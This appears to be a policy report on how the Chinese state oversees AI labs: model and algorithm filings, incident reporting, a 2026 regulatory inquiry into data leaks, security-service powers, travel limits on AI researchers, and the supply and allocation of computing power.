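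Almost nothing in the standard measures how capable a model is, so a lab could discover a much better way to train models and pass every test without officials learning of the discovery. The translators at CSET doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

The number of filings makes close study harder still. The CAC had completed 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and Sabio puts the total at 988 by 30 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert counted 48 in January and February, in *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 72 more in March and April. That leaves 120 for May and June, or about two a day. Another 598 apps had gone through a lighter procedure for products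 that only call a model someone else has filed.

### Algorithms, incidents and software flaws

Rules that took effect in 2022 separately require companies to register the algorithms behind services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Most public chatbots need this registration as well as the model filing. A company has ten working days after launch to submit the algorithm's type, its use and a self-assessment. It must also publish a summary of how the algorithm works and what it is for. These summaries are too general to help a competitor.

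The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting basic research, training data and computing infrastructure and to improving risk monitoring, but it does not require labs to report their research. The increase in fines, to as much as 10 million yuan in the most serious cases, matters more. Separate CAC rules, in force since 1 November 2025, require most companies to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours.

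Since September 2021, companies have had to report security flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Nobody may share an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. The rule covers an AI lab's apps and the software that runs its models. It predates the chatbot boom, and it is unclear whether it covers a prompt that gets around a model's safety training.

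In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a piece of free software used across the internet, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry heard about the flaw from other organisations about two weeks later. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from an official partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. The ministry imposed this punishment even though the two-day deadline for a product's maker did not clearly apply to Alibaba Cloud, which did not make Log4j.

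*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, concluded that the system also passes flaw reports to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Unrepaired flaws are useful for breaking into computers. If that conclusion is right, this is the clearest case of the intelligence services receiving information that companies must give to a regulator, though the information concerns software flaws, not AI research.

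### The September 2026 inquiry

In September 2026, accusations by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave outsiders a rare chance to see how much the CAC knew about the labs. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, alleged that seven Chinese labs had used Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic had made a similar charge against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The September report also alleged that some labs had forwarded their own users' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own.

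Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It alleged that Moonshot got around this with 5,380 fraudulent accounts and relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, a user whom Anthropic judged likely to belong to the Chinese military had asked Moonshot's chatbot about a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Other relayed material came from a Chinese police case-management system. Anthropic competes with these labs and has an interest in stricter limits on them, but it could also see the traffic.

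Within twelve days the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator summoned all seven companies, then focused on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report, according to a post by one of the reporters that Stan quoted. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to find out how serious the leak was, according to a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. By 22 September neither company had commented and the CAC had not decided on a penalty. This account of the inquiry relies entirely on The Information's unnamed sources.

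If the account is accurate, the CAC probably had not known that user requests were leaving the country. It acted soon after a foreign company published the allegation, chose its targets from that company's examples, and had to interview people to measure the damage. A regulator that could monitor the labs' servers in real time would not have needed the company's report or the interviews. The filing system should in principle have helped, since Sabio lists outside services among the things a company must describe. But a company could leave such a service out of its filing, or start using it after approval.

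Officials may instead have known and done nothing until the story became embarrassing. American law enforcement and intelligence agencies had suggested something similar on 8 September, when they said that six Chinese companies were distilling American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation. The CAC's inquiry did not focus on Alibaba, which accounted for about 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, and this is consistent with officials tolerating distillation itself. It would be much harder to explain why they would tolerate the leak of police and military material to an American company. Most likely, officials knew or suspected that labs were copying American models but did not know that the labs were sending users' data with their requests.

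The CAC could nevertheless summon seven of the country's leading AI companies and send staff into two of them without going to court. So it can find out much more about what happens inside a lab once it has a reason to look than it routinely knows.

### What the security services can demand

China's security services have their own legal powers to obtain help and information. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law imposes a general duty to assist intelligence work "in accordance with law" and requires people to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask organisations and citizens for necessary help. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the rights and interests of individuals and organisations.

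Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021, police and state security bodies that need data to protect national security or investigate a crime must go through "strict approval procedures", and the organisations that hold the data must cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. The law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form, which would seem to include model weights, training data and laboratory notes. The Cybersecurity Law adds a duty to give technical support to the police and state security.

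Lawyers disagree about how far these duties reach. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei gave American regulators a legal opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law did not let officials order a manufacturer to build secret access into its equipment. On this reading, the phrase "in accordance with law" limits the duty, so an agency needs a specific legal power for each demand. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that such limits mean little when no court will enforce them against the security services.

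Clarke's objection is stronger than the narrower reading when an agency is determined to get its way, because a founder who received a demand could not even publicise it lawfully. The narrower reading may still describe ordinary practice, where officials follow their own approval rules because nobody has a reason to break them.

There is no documented case of the state using either law to make a frontier lab hand over weights, research or user data. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the duty of secrecy would keep a successful demand out of the public record. The laws establish at most that a Chinese lab cannot promise its users or foreign partners that the security services will never see their data.

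The relayed requests in Anthropic's report show information moving the other way. If Anthropic identified the users correctly, people working for the military and the police were typing sensitive material into commercial chatbots, and the labs failed to protect it. A security service that closely supervised these companies would probably have stopped military and police users from doing this.

### Whether labs must share research with each other

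No known Chinese law, regulation or published plan requires private AI labs to share unpublished research with each other, and no known news report describes an order to do so. Some forecasts of Chinese AI assume that the state will eventually make the labs pool their discoveries.

The existing rules weigh slightly against making companies share their secrets with each other. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires companies to protect trade secrets. Article 19 forbids officials and outside evaluators from leaking what they learn during reviews, so an evaluator who passed DeepSeek's training methods to Alibaba would be breaking the regulation that gave him access to them. The leadership could override these protections, but an official who did so without its approval would be taking a risk.

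Research grants come closest to compulsory sharing. The science ministry's 2022 round included an open-source condition, and partners in joint projects exchange results. Neither form of sharing covers a company's work outside the grant.

Rival companies work with each other and with the state in standards groups. Forty-one organisations drafted the national standard on generative AI, among them DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also took part. Moonshot, Zhipu, StepFun, ByteDance and Tencent are not on the list. The members had to agree on how many test questions a company needs and how clean its data must be. They could do so without revealing how they train their models, though engineers who meet regularly probably learn something about one another's methods.

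The AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body, visited companies in 2026. Officials and competitors can ask questions on such visits, but the host decides what to show them. The visits are therefore much weaker evidence of sharing than a rule requiring labs to open their records would be.

Labs learn far more from what their rivals choose to publish. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with a detailed paper on its design. Seven months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which used a very similar architecture, including DeepSeek's method of reducing the memory a model needs for long texts. Moonshot got this tested design without any official's help, and any American company could have done the same. If the state wants labs to learn from each other, publication already achieves much of that, which may be one reason it has not ordered them to share their work.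 But labs usually leave their training data and most of their failed experiments out of their papers, so a compulsory exchange would be useful mainly for sharing those.

The distillation campaigns are indirect evidence that the labs do not pool even material they could easily share. Anthropic described separate operations by different companies, several of them running in the same months. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors. If an authority had been coordinating the labs, one of them could have collected the answers and given copies to the rest, at lower cost and with less risk of discovery. The labs may have wanted answers to different questions, and Anthropic may have missed some private trading. Even so, companies that each build their own network of false accounts to question the same American model do not appear to belong to one research programme.

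## Travel limits on AI researchers and founders

Much of an AI lab's knowledge is in the heads of a few researchers, who could take it abroad, while filing rules and data laws cover only what the lab has written down. Since early 2025, four news organisations, all relying on unnamed sources, have reported that Chinese officials are restricting these researchers' trips abroad, at first with advice and later with permits and exit bans. No known published rule requires AI researchers at private companies to ask permission before they travel.

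### From advice to permits

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to stay away from the United States. According to a summary in the Taipei Times (2025), officials feared that travellers would give away confidential information about China's progress, and that Washington might have an executive detained to use as a bargaining chip. The second fear has a precedent, since Canada arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou in 2018 at America's request.

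The limits on travel to the US fell short of a formal ban. GZERO Media (2025) described them as a set of warnings from officials in the technology hubs of Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang. On their return, travellers had to report in detail on whom they had met, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, so officials evidently expected some trips to go ahead.

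Later in March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely. According to a summary by Firstpost, High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the lab, was holding the passports of these employees, who included research and development staff. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that it was unclear whether the company or the government had imposed the restriction. It was also unclear how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees were affected. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* added that Liang, the founder, had declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris that February. This is weak evidence of a travel limit, because founders decline conference invitations for many reasons.

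The next report, published by Bloomberg on 26 May 2026, described a much firmer system. Government agencies had begun requiring people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026).

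On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed permission to travel, even for short trips, because officials considered the executives' work critical to national security. According to the Ukrainian news site Internetua, two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several people about the family rule. Officials planned to add more names over time. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) stressed that, in Bloomberg's account, the measures did not stop everyone on the list from travelling, and it was uncertain whether they covered every listed person's family.

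### How the permit system is said to work

Bloomberg's sources attributed the list to "government agencies" without naming them. The state planner, the science ministry, the internet regulator and the security services would all have reasons to take part, but the published accounts do not show which of them decides. The approving authority is also unclear and could be a ministry in Beijing, a provincial office or several bodies at once.

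According to Information Age, the list includes founders, researchers and executives, and officials choose them by the importance of their work, not by seniority alone. This makes sense in an AI lab, where a researcher two years out of university who worked out how to train a model on fewer chips may know more that a rival would want than the chief financial officer does. Bloomberg observed that many of China's best AI specialists made their names only after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in private companies, so the older lists of senior scientists would have missed them.

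Accounts conflict over who holds researchers' passports. At DeepSeek, the parent company reportedly held them. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* claims that top researchers at other companies are also handing their passports to employers, and attributes the wider controls to Bloomberg. The other accounts of the May report mention approval for trips but not the surrender of passports. The Next Web also dates the DeepSeek case to 2026, a year late, so its account needs corroboration.

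Chinese officials have long faced similar rules. Song and Guan (2026) explain in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that public bodies have internal procedures for keeping their officials' travel documents and approving trips. These procedures differ from an exit ban. An official who travels without permission can get into trouble at work, but border guards will stop him only if a competent authority has formally barred him from leaving and told the immigration service.

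The legal category of "public officials" includes managers of state-owned companies and of publicly funded research institutions. It probably covers the heads of state laboratories such as BAAI, but it does not cover an engineer at Alibaba. Bloomberg therefore describes a practice being extended from the state sector to private companies. How the state enforces the limits on private founders remains unexplained, because a public body can dismiss a manager who disobeys, but the state has no such ordinary power over a founder.

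Rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, provide a closer precedent. Chinese state media reported in June 2025 that many senior executives had resigned from state-owned rare-earth producers and that foreign firms were recruiting them. According to Asia Times, authorities in parts of the country then tried out several controls:

- Staff who left could not work for similar companies overseas for three years.
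- Employees in key posts had to tell the Party organisation in advance if their children planned to study abroad.
- Relatives of core staff had to apply well ahead of any foreign trip.
- Documents sent from company networks carried digital watermarks, which set off an alert if they turned up overseas.

The family rule that Bloomberg reported for AI executives closely resembles the one for rare-earth staff. Officials may have copied the rare-earth rule, although no source says so.

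### What Chinese law allows

Since 2013, Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law has let central government departments bar any citizen from leaving China if they decide the departure may endanger national security or interests, even if the person has broken no rule. This contradicts observers cited by Asia Times, who say that before this year authorities could stop someone only during a criminal investigation.

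In July 2026 the State Council added a regulation, Order 841, which took effect on 15 September. Its Article 4 allows travel bans on citizens who violate export controls, rules on technology trade or similar regulations in ways that "may endanger" China's industrial or technological security. According to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry or another central department decides on a ban and notifies the immigration service, which enforces it at the border. The department must give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to appeal. It can skip this notice if telling the person might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so someone could first learn of a ban at the airport.

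Article 4 also allows bans of six months to three years for document fraud and for crimes committed abroad. It sets no time limit for bans over technology.

Lawyers and political scientists interpret the order differently. Song and Guan say it creates no general system of exit approval, and that nobody may be barred solely because of their occupation or employer. They say its purpose is to balance openness and security. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), thinks the order gives officials a "wide remit" because they can define security offences loosely, and that outsiders will understand its reach only once there are cases. In a note quoted in Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026), the consultancy Trivium called the rules a sign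 of how serious China was about stopping the transfer of important technology.

Song and Guan are probably right about the text, which makes it hard to treat Order 841 as the legal basis of the AI travel list. Article 4 requires a violation, but Bloomberg's sources say officials list people because of the work they do. An executive's teenage daughter has not violated export controls, so Article 4 would not let an official stop her from going on holiday because of her father's job. Article 12(5) could cover her if a central department decided that her departure threatened the national interest, but it provides for bans on particular people, not a permit system. The reported list therefore seems to rest on unpublished instructions, perhaps backed by the threat of a formal ban.

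| Measure | Who imposes it | Known basis | Reported use in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice not to travel | Local officials | None published | AI leaders in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, 2025 |
| Keeping passports | The employer | Internal rules in the state sector; unclear in private firms | Some DeepSeek staff, 2025 |
| Approval for each trip | Unnamed agencies | None published for private firms | Some staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other firms, 2026; some relatives |
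| Exit ban | A central government department, through the border service | Article 12(5); Order 841 since September 2026 | Two founders of the start-up Manus, 2026 |

Companies also have their own reasons to control travel. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes that outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 restrict sending technical staff abroad. According to Asia Times, the rules forbid investors to move controlled technology out of China through staff postings, technical advice or training. A company could therefore break the law by posting an engineer to a project that involves such a transfer. Song and Guan advise technology firms to set pre-departure controls for core technical staff and keep written records, and they name AI among the fields that need particular care. A cautious legal department might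 hold employees' passports because of advice like this, without any instruction from officials, so the fact that a company holds passports is weak evidence of a government order.

### The ban on Manus's founders

The best-documented exit ban in Chinese AI concerns Manus, a start-up with Chinese origins. The government later reversed its sale to the American company Meta. In March 2026 the NDRC summoned two Manus co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that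 they could still travel within China.

A foreign ministry spokesman said the next day that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). Later reports support the original story. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) cites an August Financial Times report that Beijing planned to lift the ban now that Manus had cancelled the sale. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that by 8 October Xiao was free to leave and the company had raised more than $500 million.

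The plan to release the two men followed the cancellation, which suggests that officials used the ban as leverage to undo the sale. They may also have wanted the men available for questioning, but that explains the timing less well. The ban was tied to one dispute and ended for Xiao a few months after it began. It was a different measure from the list of AI staff, and Newtalk notes that there is no evidence that the Manus case led to the limits on families.

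The ban also came months before Order 841, so the state evidently did not need the order to impose it. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, sees the order as a clear legal basis for such bans.

Xiao and Ji were based in Singapore, and the ban affected them only because they went to Beijing when the NDRC summoned them. Other founders who have moved abroad have probably noticed this, and may prefer to answer a similar summons by video rather than travel to China.

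### How many people, and how many refusals

No published source gives the number of people on the list, which could be anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand. The Next Web describes the affected population as growing to "several thousand researchers" but cites no source for the figure. According to Information Age, Bloomberg's sources did not specify how widely the limits applied or to which roles.

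The refusal rate matters at least as much. If officials approve nearly every request, they mainly learn who is going where, which is similar to what they wanted travellers to report in 2025. If they refuse most requests, the system amounts to an exit ban without the written notice or right of appeal that Order 841 normally requires. None of the reports gives the refusal rate or how long officials take to answer. People may also stop asking, and a count of refusals would miss them.

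There is also no official confirmation. The State Council's press office did not immediately respond to questions about the 2025 advice, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek responded to Information Age in May 2026. Still, the Wall Street Journal, The Information, the Financial Times and Bloomberg each did their own reporting, and their accounts consistently describe tightening restrictions. Officials very likely do restrict some AI specialists' travel, but the details of the permit system and the family rule come from Bloomberg alone.

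Sightings abroad are weak evidence for or against these claims. No public record shows a researcher known to be on the list at a foreign conference, but the reports name no listed researchers, so nobody could recognise one. A DeepSeek engineer giving a talk in Singapore might be unlisted, or might have permission to travel. A researcher's absence would also prove little, since Chinese researchers also miss conferences because of refused visas or work deadlines.

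### Keeping people in and telling them where to work

A researcher whom the state stops from emigrating can still choose her job within China. She can move from Alibaba to Moonshot, start a company or return to a university. Under compulsory assignment, as in the older national system, officials would order her to join a particular lab or project, and she could not refuse.

None of the reports on travel limits describes an order to work at a state laboratory or on a national project, and there is no other known case of one at a private AI lab. The Manus case is informative because officials had power over two talented founders for months but, as far as the public record shows, did not send either to a state laboratory or a national project. The company went on to raise money from investors.

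The reported instruction to headhunters in Zhejiang to leave DeepSeek's staff alone comes closest to directing where people work. It would help keep a successful team together by making it harder for rivals to hire its members, but DeepSeek's researchers could still resign and look for other jobs themselves. Like the three-year rule for rare-earth staff, the instruction limits people's options without assigning them to a particular job.

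Assigning many well-known researchers would be hard to hide, because their names would disappear from their companies' papers at about the same time. A few assignments would be much harder to notice, especially if the researchers kept their old job titles.

However, travel limits do give officials some influence over people's work. A founder whose children need permission to visit a university abroad has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant it, including on matters unrelated to travel. This is a plausible effect of the family rule, but no reported case shows an official using it that way.

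### Effects on talent

No study has measured how the limits have affected emigration, recruitment or conference attendance. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but that figure includes people from other countries besides China, and most of the period came before the first reported warning in 2025. American visa policy, better jobs in China and the pandemic could all have contributed to the fall. The figure cannot show the effect of a permit system that reporters first described in May 2026.

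The limits could drive away some engineers who might otherwise have stayed in China. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers may now have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave, since leaving is easier before their work becomes strategically important. Those who left would do so before officials had any reason to list them.

Chinese researchers who are already abroad risk being unable to leave again if they return. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done very well at bringing talent home in recent years, but that these might now be "one way journeys". He was not surprised by the restrictions, given that American companies offer top researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A permit system may stop some researchers from accepting those offers. It could also discourage others from returning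 as Song-Chun Zhu did, and a count of refused trips would not include the people who stayed away.

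## Who builds, owns and allocates computing power

Chinese AI labs are shorter of chips than of talent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, told investors in 2026 that American labs led in talent, models and products because they had more computing resources, according to meeting minutes described by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were genuine.

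Chinese companies, the party-state and Washington each control part of the chain that brings computing power to a lab:

| Step | Who decides | What the party-state does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making Chinese chips | Designers such as Huawei and factories such as SMIC, within limits that American export rules impose | Supports the factories; reportedly gives Huawei priority at SMIC |
| Buying foreign chips | Washington decides what Nvidia may sell; Chinese companies decide what to order | Permits or discourages purchases, often without a published rule |
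| Building data centres | Technology giants, Huawei, state telecoms operators, data-centre landlords and cities | Chooses favoured regions and subsidises power |
| Using the chips | The owner, or a tenant who rents them | Subsidises rent and runs platforms that match users with spare capacity |

### Where the chips come from

Analysts usually count AI computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total available to Chinese users at about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It came from four sources:

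- chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can use remotely, about 1,026,000
- Chinese-made chips, about 904,000
- foreign chips that companies bought legally, about 460,000
- smuggled chips, about 452,000

The figures for remote access and smuggling are partly guesswork. A single American case involving $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The official count provides a rough check on the total inside China. China Daily reported that the NDRC put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.882 million petaflops at the end of March 2026. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.9 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's three categories inside China.

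The largest of the four sources of computing power depends on US policy. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips, most of them in Southeast Asia. This has affected Chinese labs' plans more visibly than any Chinese government instruction about chips. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that as a result Zhipu had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model and Moonshot had warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

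Chinese factories can't easily fill the gap. Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the domestic computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate, but it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Chinese companies that design their own chips also depend on factories abroad, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some of their orders for advanced chips. SMIC, Hua Hong and several manufacturers linked to Huawei are expanding with government support, according to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

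The state's clearest reported intervention is at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Officials had begun to influence how SMIC distributed its output and were trying to put Huawei first, according to people cited in a late 2025 Wall Street Journal article carried by Magzter. This would be central allocation of factory capacity, a scarce resource, to a chip designer, but Huawei then had to decide which customers got the finished chips.

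Newswav's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* reports that large technology companies rushed to order Huawei's Ascend 950 after DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, and that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of the chips. Whoever decides which orders are filled first has real power over the labs. Officials may influence those decisions, but the accounts of Huawei's sales describe the company dividing its stock among customers.

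### The state's computing schemes

In 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which encourages companies to build data centres in western provinces with cheap renewable power instead of in crowded eastern cities. The scheme now has eight regional hubs and ten data-centre clusters, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026). It began as a plan for data centres of every kind. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) notes that a year after the launch China had 633 large data centres but only 60 built for AI. Many western sites still mainly store data or do ordinary computing, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*.

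A second scheme, the national integrated computing network, is meant to connect these centres. South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* described the original plan, under which central agencies would consolidate and allocate computing resources, and the hubs would supply most of the country's computing power by 2025. The 15th Five-Year Plan continues the project. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains that American chip controls have pushed planners to get more out of the hardware China already has. Under the Five-Year Plan, they are to do this through national infrastructure, local government oversight and wider corporate use of cloud computing. The plan also calls for more state-backed platforms to pool capacity and route work to it.

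The main national platform for monitoring and dispatch is already connected to about 70% of China's AI computing power, according to Science and Technology Daily. The connection mainly lets officials see what capacity exists and offer it to users. This falls short of central control, because to take chips from one paying customer and give them to another, officials would need a separate legal power or would have to order the owner to do it. At a press conference in 2026, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play the decisive role in the network, and the commission would coordinate and give guidance.

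The state has more direct authority over the telecoms operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom than over private companies, because it owns them and the Party appoints their leaders. They build data centres and rent out computing power, as Alibaba does. In 2024, China Mobile opened a centre with about 20,000 AI chips in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. The government could tell such an operator to reserve chips for a national training project without having to negotiate with a founder.

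Local governments mostly influence computing power through subsidies. Under a compute voucher scheme, the city pays part of a company's bill for renting computing time from an approved provider. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers. They can matter a great deal to a start-up with twenty employees, but the whole programme is worth 2% of what Tencent had planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2027. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. These discounts could change which chips an operator buys, but they wouldn't affect which lab rents them.

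### What dispatch can and cannot do

Dispatch, in computing, means sending a job to a machine that has room for it. The platform receives data from each data centre on what chips it has, how many are free and what they cost. A user submits a job with its requirements, and the platform finds a suitable centre, sends the software and data there, and returns the result. This suits work that divides into independent pieces. If a million people ask a chatbot questions, a centre in Guizhou can process half of them and one in Gansu the other half, without the two centres having to exchange data.

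Training one large model is different, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. If two distant data centres each train a copy of a trillion-parameter model, they must combine their updates after every step so that both continue from the same model. At two bytes per parameter, each update is two terabytes. Sending it over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds, while the calculation might take 20, so the chips would be idle nearly 90% of the time. Inside one data centre, thousands of connections work in parallel, and the exchange takes a few seconds at most.

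Engineers can reduce the problem with more fibre, or with training methods that let each site run hundreds of steps before exchanging data with the others. Both work best with a few large, similar sites, but spare capacity in China is often spread in small amounts across many sites and many kinds of chip.

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, explains why chips from different makers are hard to combine. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and others use different software, communication methods and number formats. Code for one may not run on another, and the same calculation may round differently. The chips also run at different speeds. If half finish a step in 10 seconds and the rest need 25, the faster ones sit idle for 15 seconds at every step. Engineers could give the slower chips less work, but they would have to rebalance the whole system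 whenever machines failed. Software from SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can assign separate jobs to different makes of chip, but Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several makes.

Spare chips are also hard to use for a large training run, because the run needs the same chips for weeks and a chip that is free tonight may be busy tomorrow. The final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a new model, since researchers first have to test designs and data on smaller versions. A lab therefore needs priority on a large cluster for many months.

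Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by a data-centre services company, makes a much stronger claim for distributed computing. In December 2025 China switched on a research network that joins 40 cities and reportedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That may be possible for well-matched machines linked by dedicated fibre, but most Chinese data centres lack such links, and the links would not remove the differences between Cambricon and Huawei chips. China Daily, a state newspaper with little reason to criticise the programme, acknowledged that scheduling across regions was not yet fully in place and that delays and bandwidth limits between east and west were unresolved.

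Distance between the chips and the researchers matters much less. An engineer in Beijing can start a training run in Malaysia and check on it the next morning, as long as the chips are close together. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese labs could use overseas data centres for large-scale training, citing communication delays. But AsiaOne described overseas rental as a crucial way for Chinese developers to train their most advanced models, which suggests that ChinaTalk was too pessimistic.

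### Private money and the largest clusters

Private companies spend more on AI computing than the published state schemes do. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure. The Financial Times reported at the end of 2025 that ByteDance planned about 160 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026. Direct investment in the eight national hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, according to China's National Data Administration, and China Mobile budgeted 37.3 billion yuan for computing in 2025. These figures cover different periods and partly overlap, since private companies also build in the hubs, but the gap is too wide for these problems to explain.

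The companies also change these plans for their own reasons. Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, according to AsiaOne's sources. It may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba plans to use more chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and ByteDance will spend more on chips it designs itself while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. It would be odd for each company to favour its own supplier if the state were allocating domestic chips centrally.

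No public register lists the owners of Chinese AI clusters, so researchers look for the clusters in satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site near Hohhot for Epoch AI. They bought satellite images, counted the cooling units on the roofs and calculated how much heat the buildings could remove, which indicates how much power the servers inside can use. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings probably contained.

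Cottier and Bye estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because estimating the number of chips from cooling towers takes many steps. The table compares the site with other large clusters. The conversions for DeepSeek, Meituan and China Mobile are approximate.

| Cluster | Who owns or runs it | Size in H100-equivalents |
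| --- | --- | --- |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei owns the chips | 81,000 |
| Wuhu, Anhui | Huawei | probably similar or slightly larger |
| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | VNET, a data-centre company whose tenants may own the chips | probably similar or slightly larger |
| DeepSeek's planned site, Inner Mongolia | DeepSeek | about 80,000, from 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips |
| Cluster that trained LongCat 2.0 | Meituan ran the training; the chips' owner is unclear | about 17,000, from 50,000 chips |
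| Hohhot centre, at its opening in 2024 | China Mobile | about 7,000 |

The companies in the table that own or run the biggest sites are not state telecoms operators. Huawei is formally owned by its employees, although it works closely with the government. DeepSeek's project is still a plan, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) attributes it to people familiar with the project. The table also leaves out computing power abroad. ChinaTalk said the largest uncertainty in its estimate of remote access was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance.

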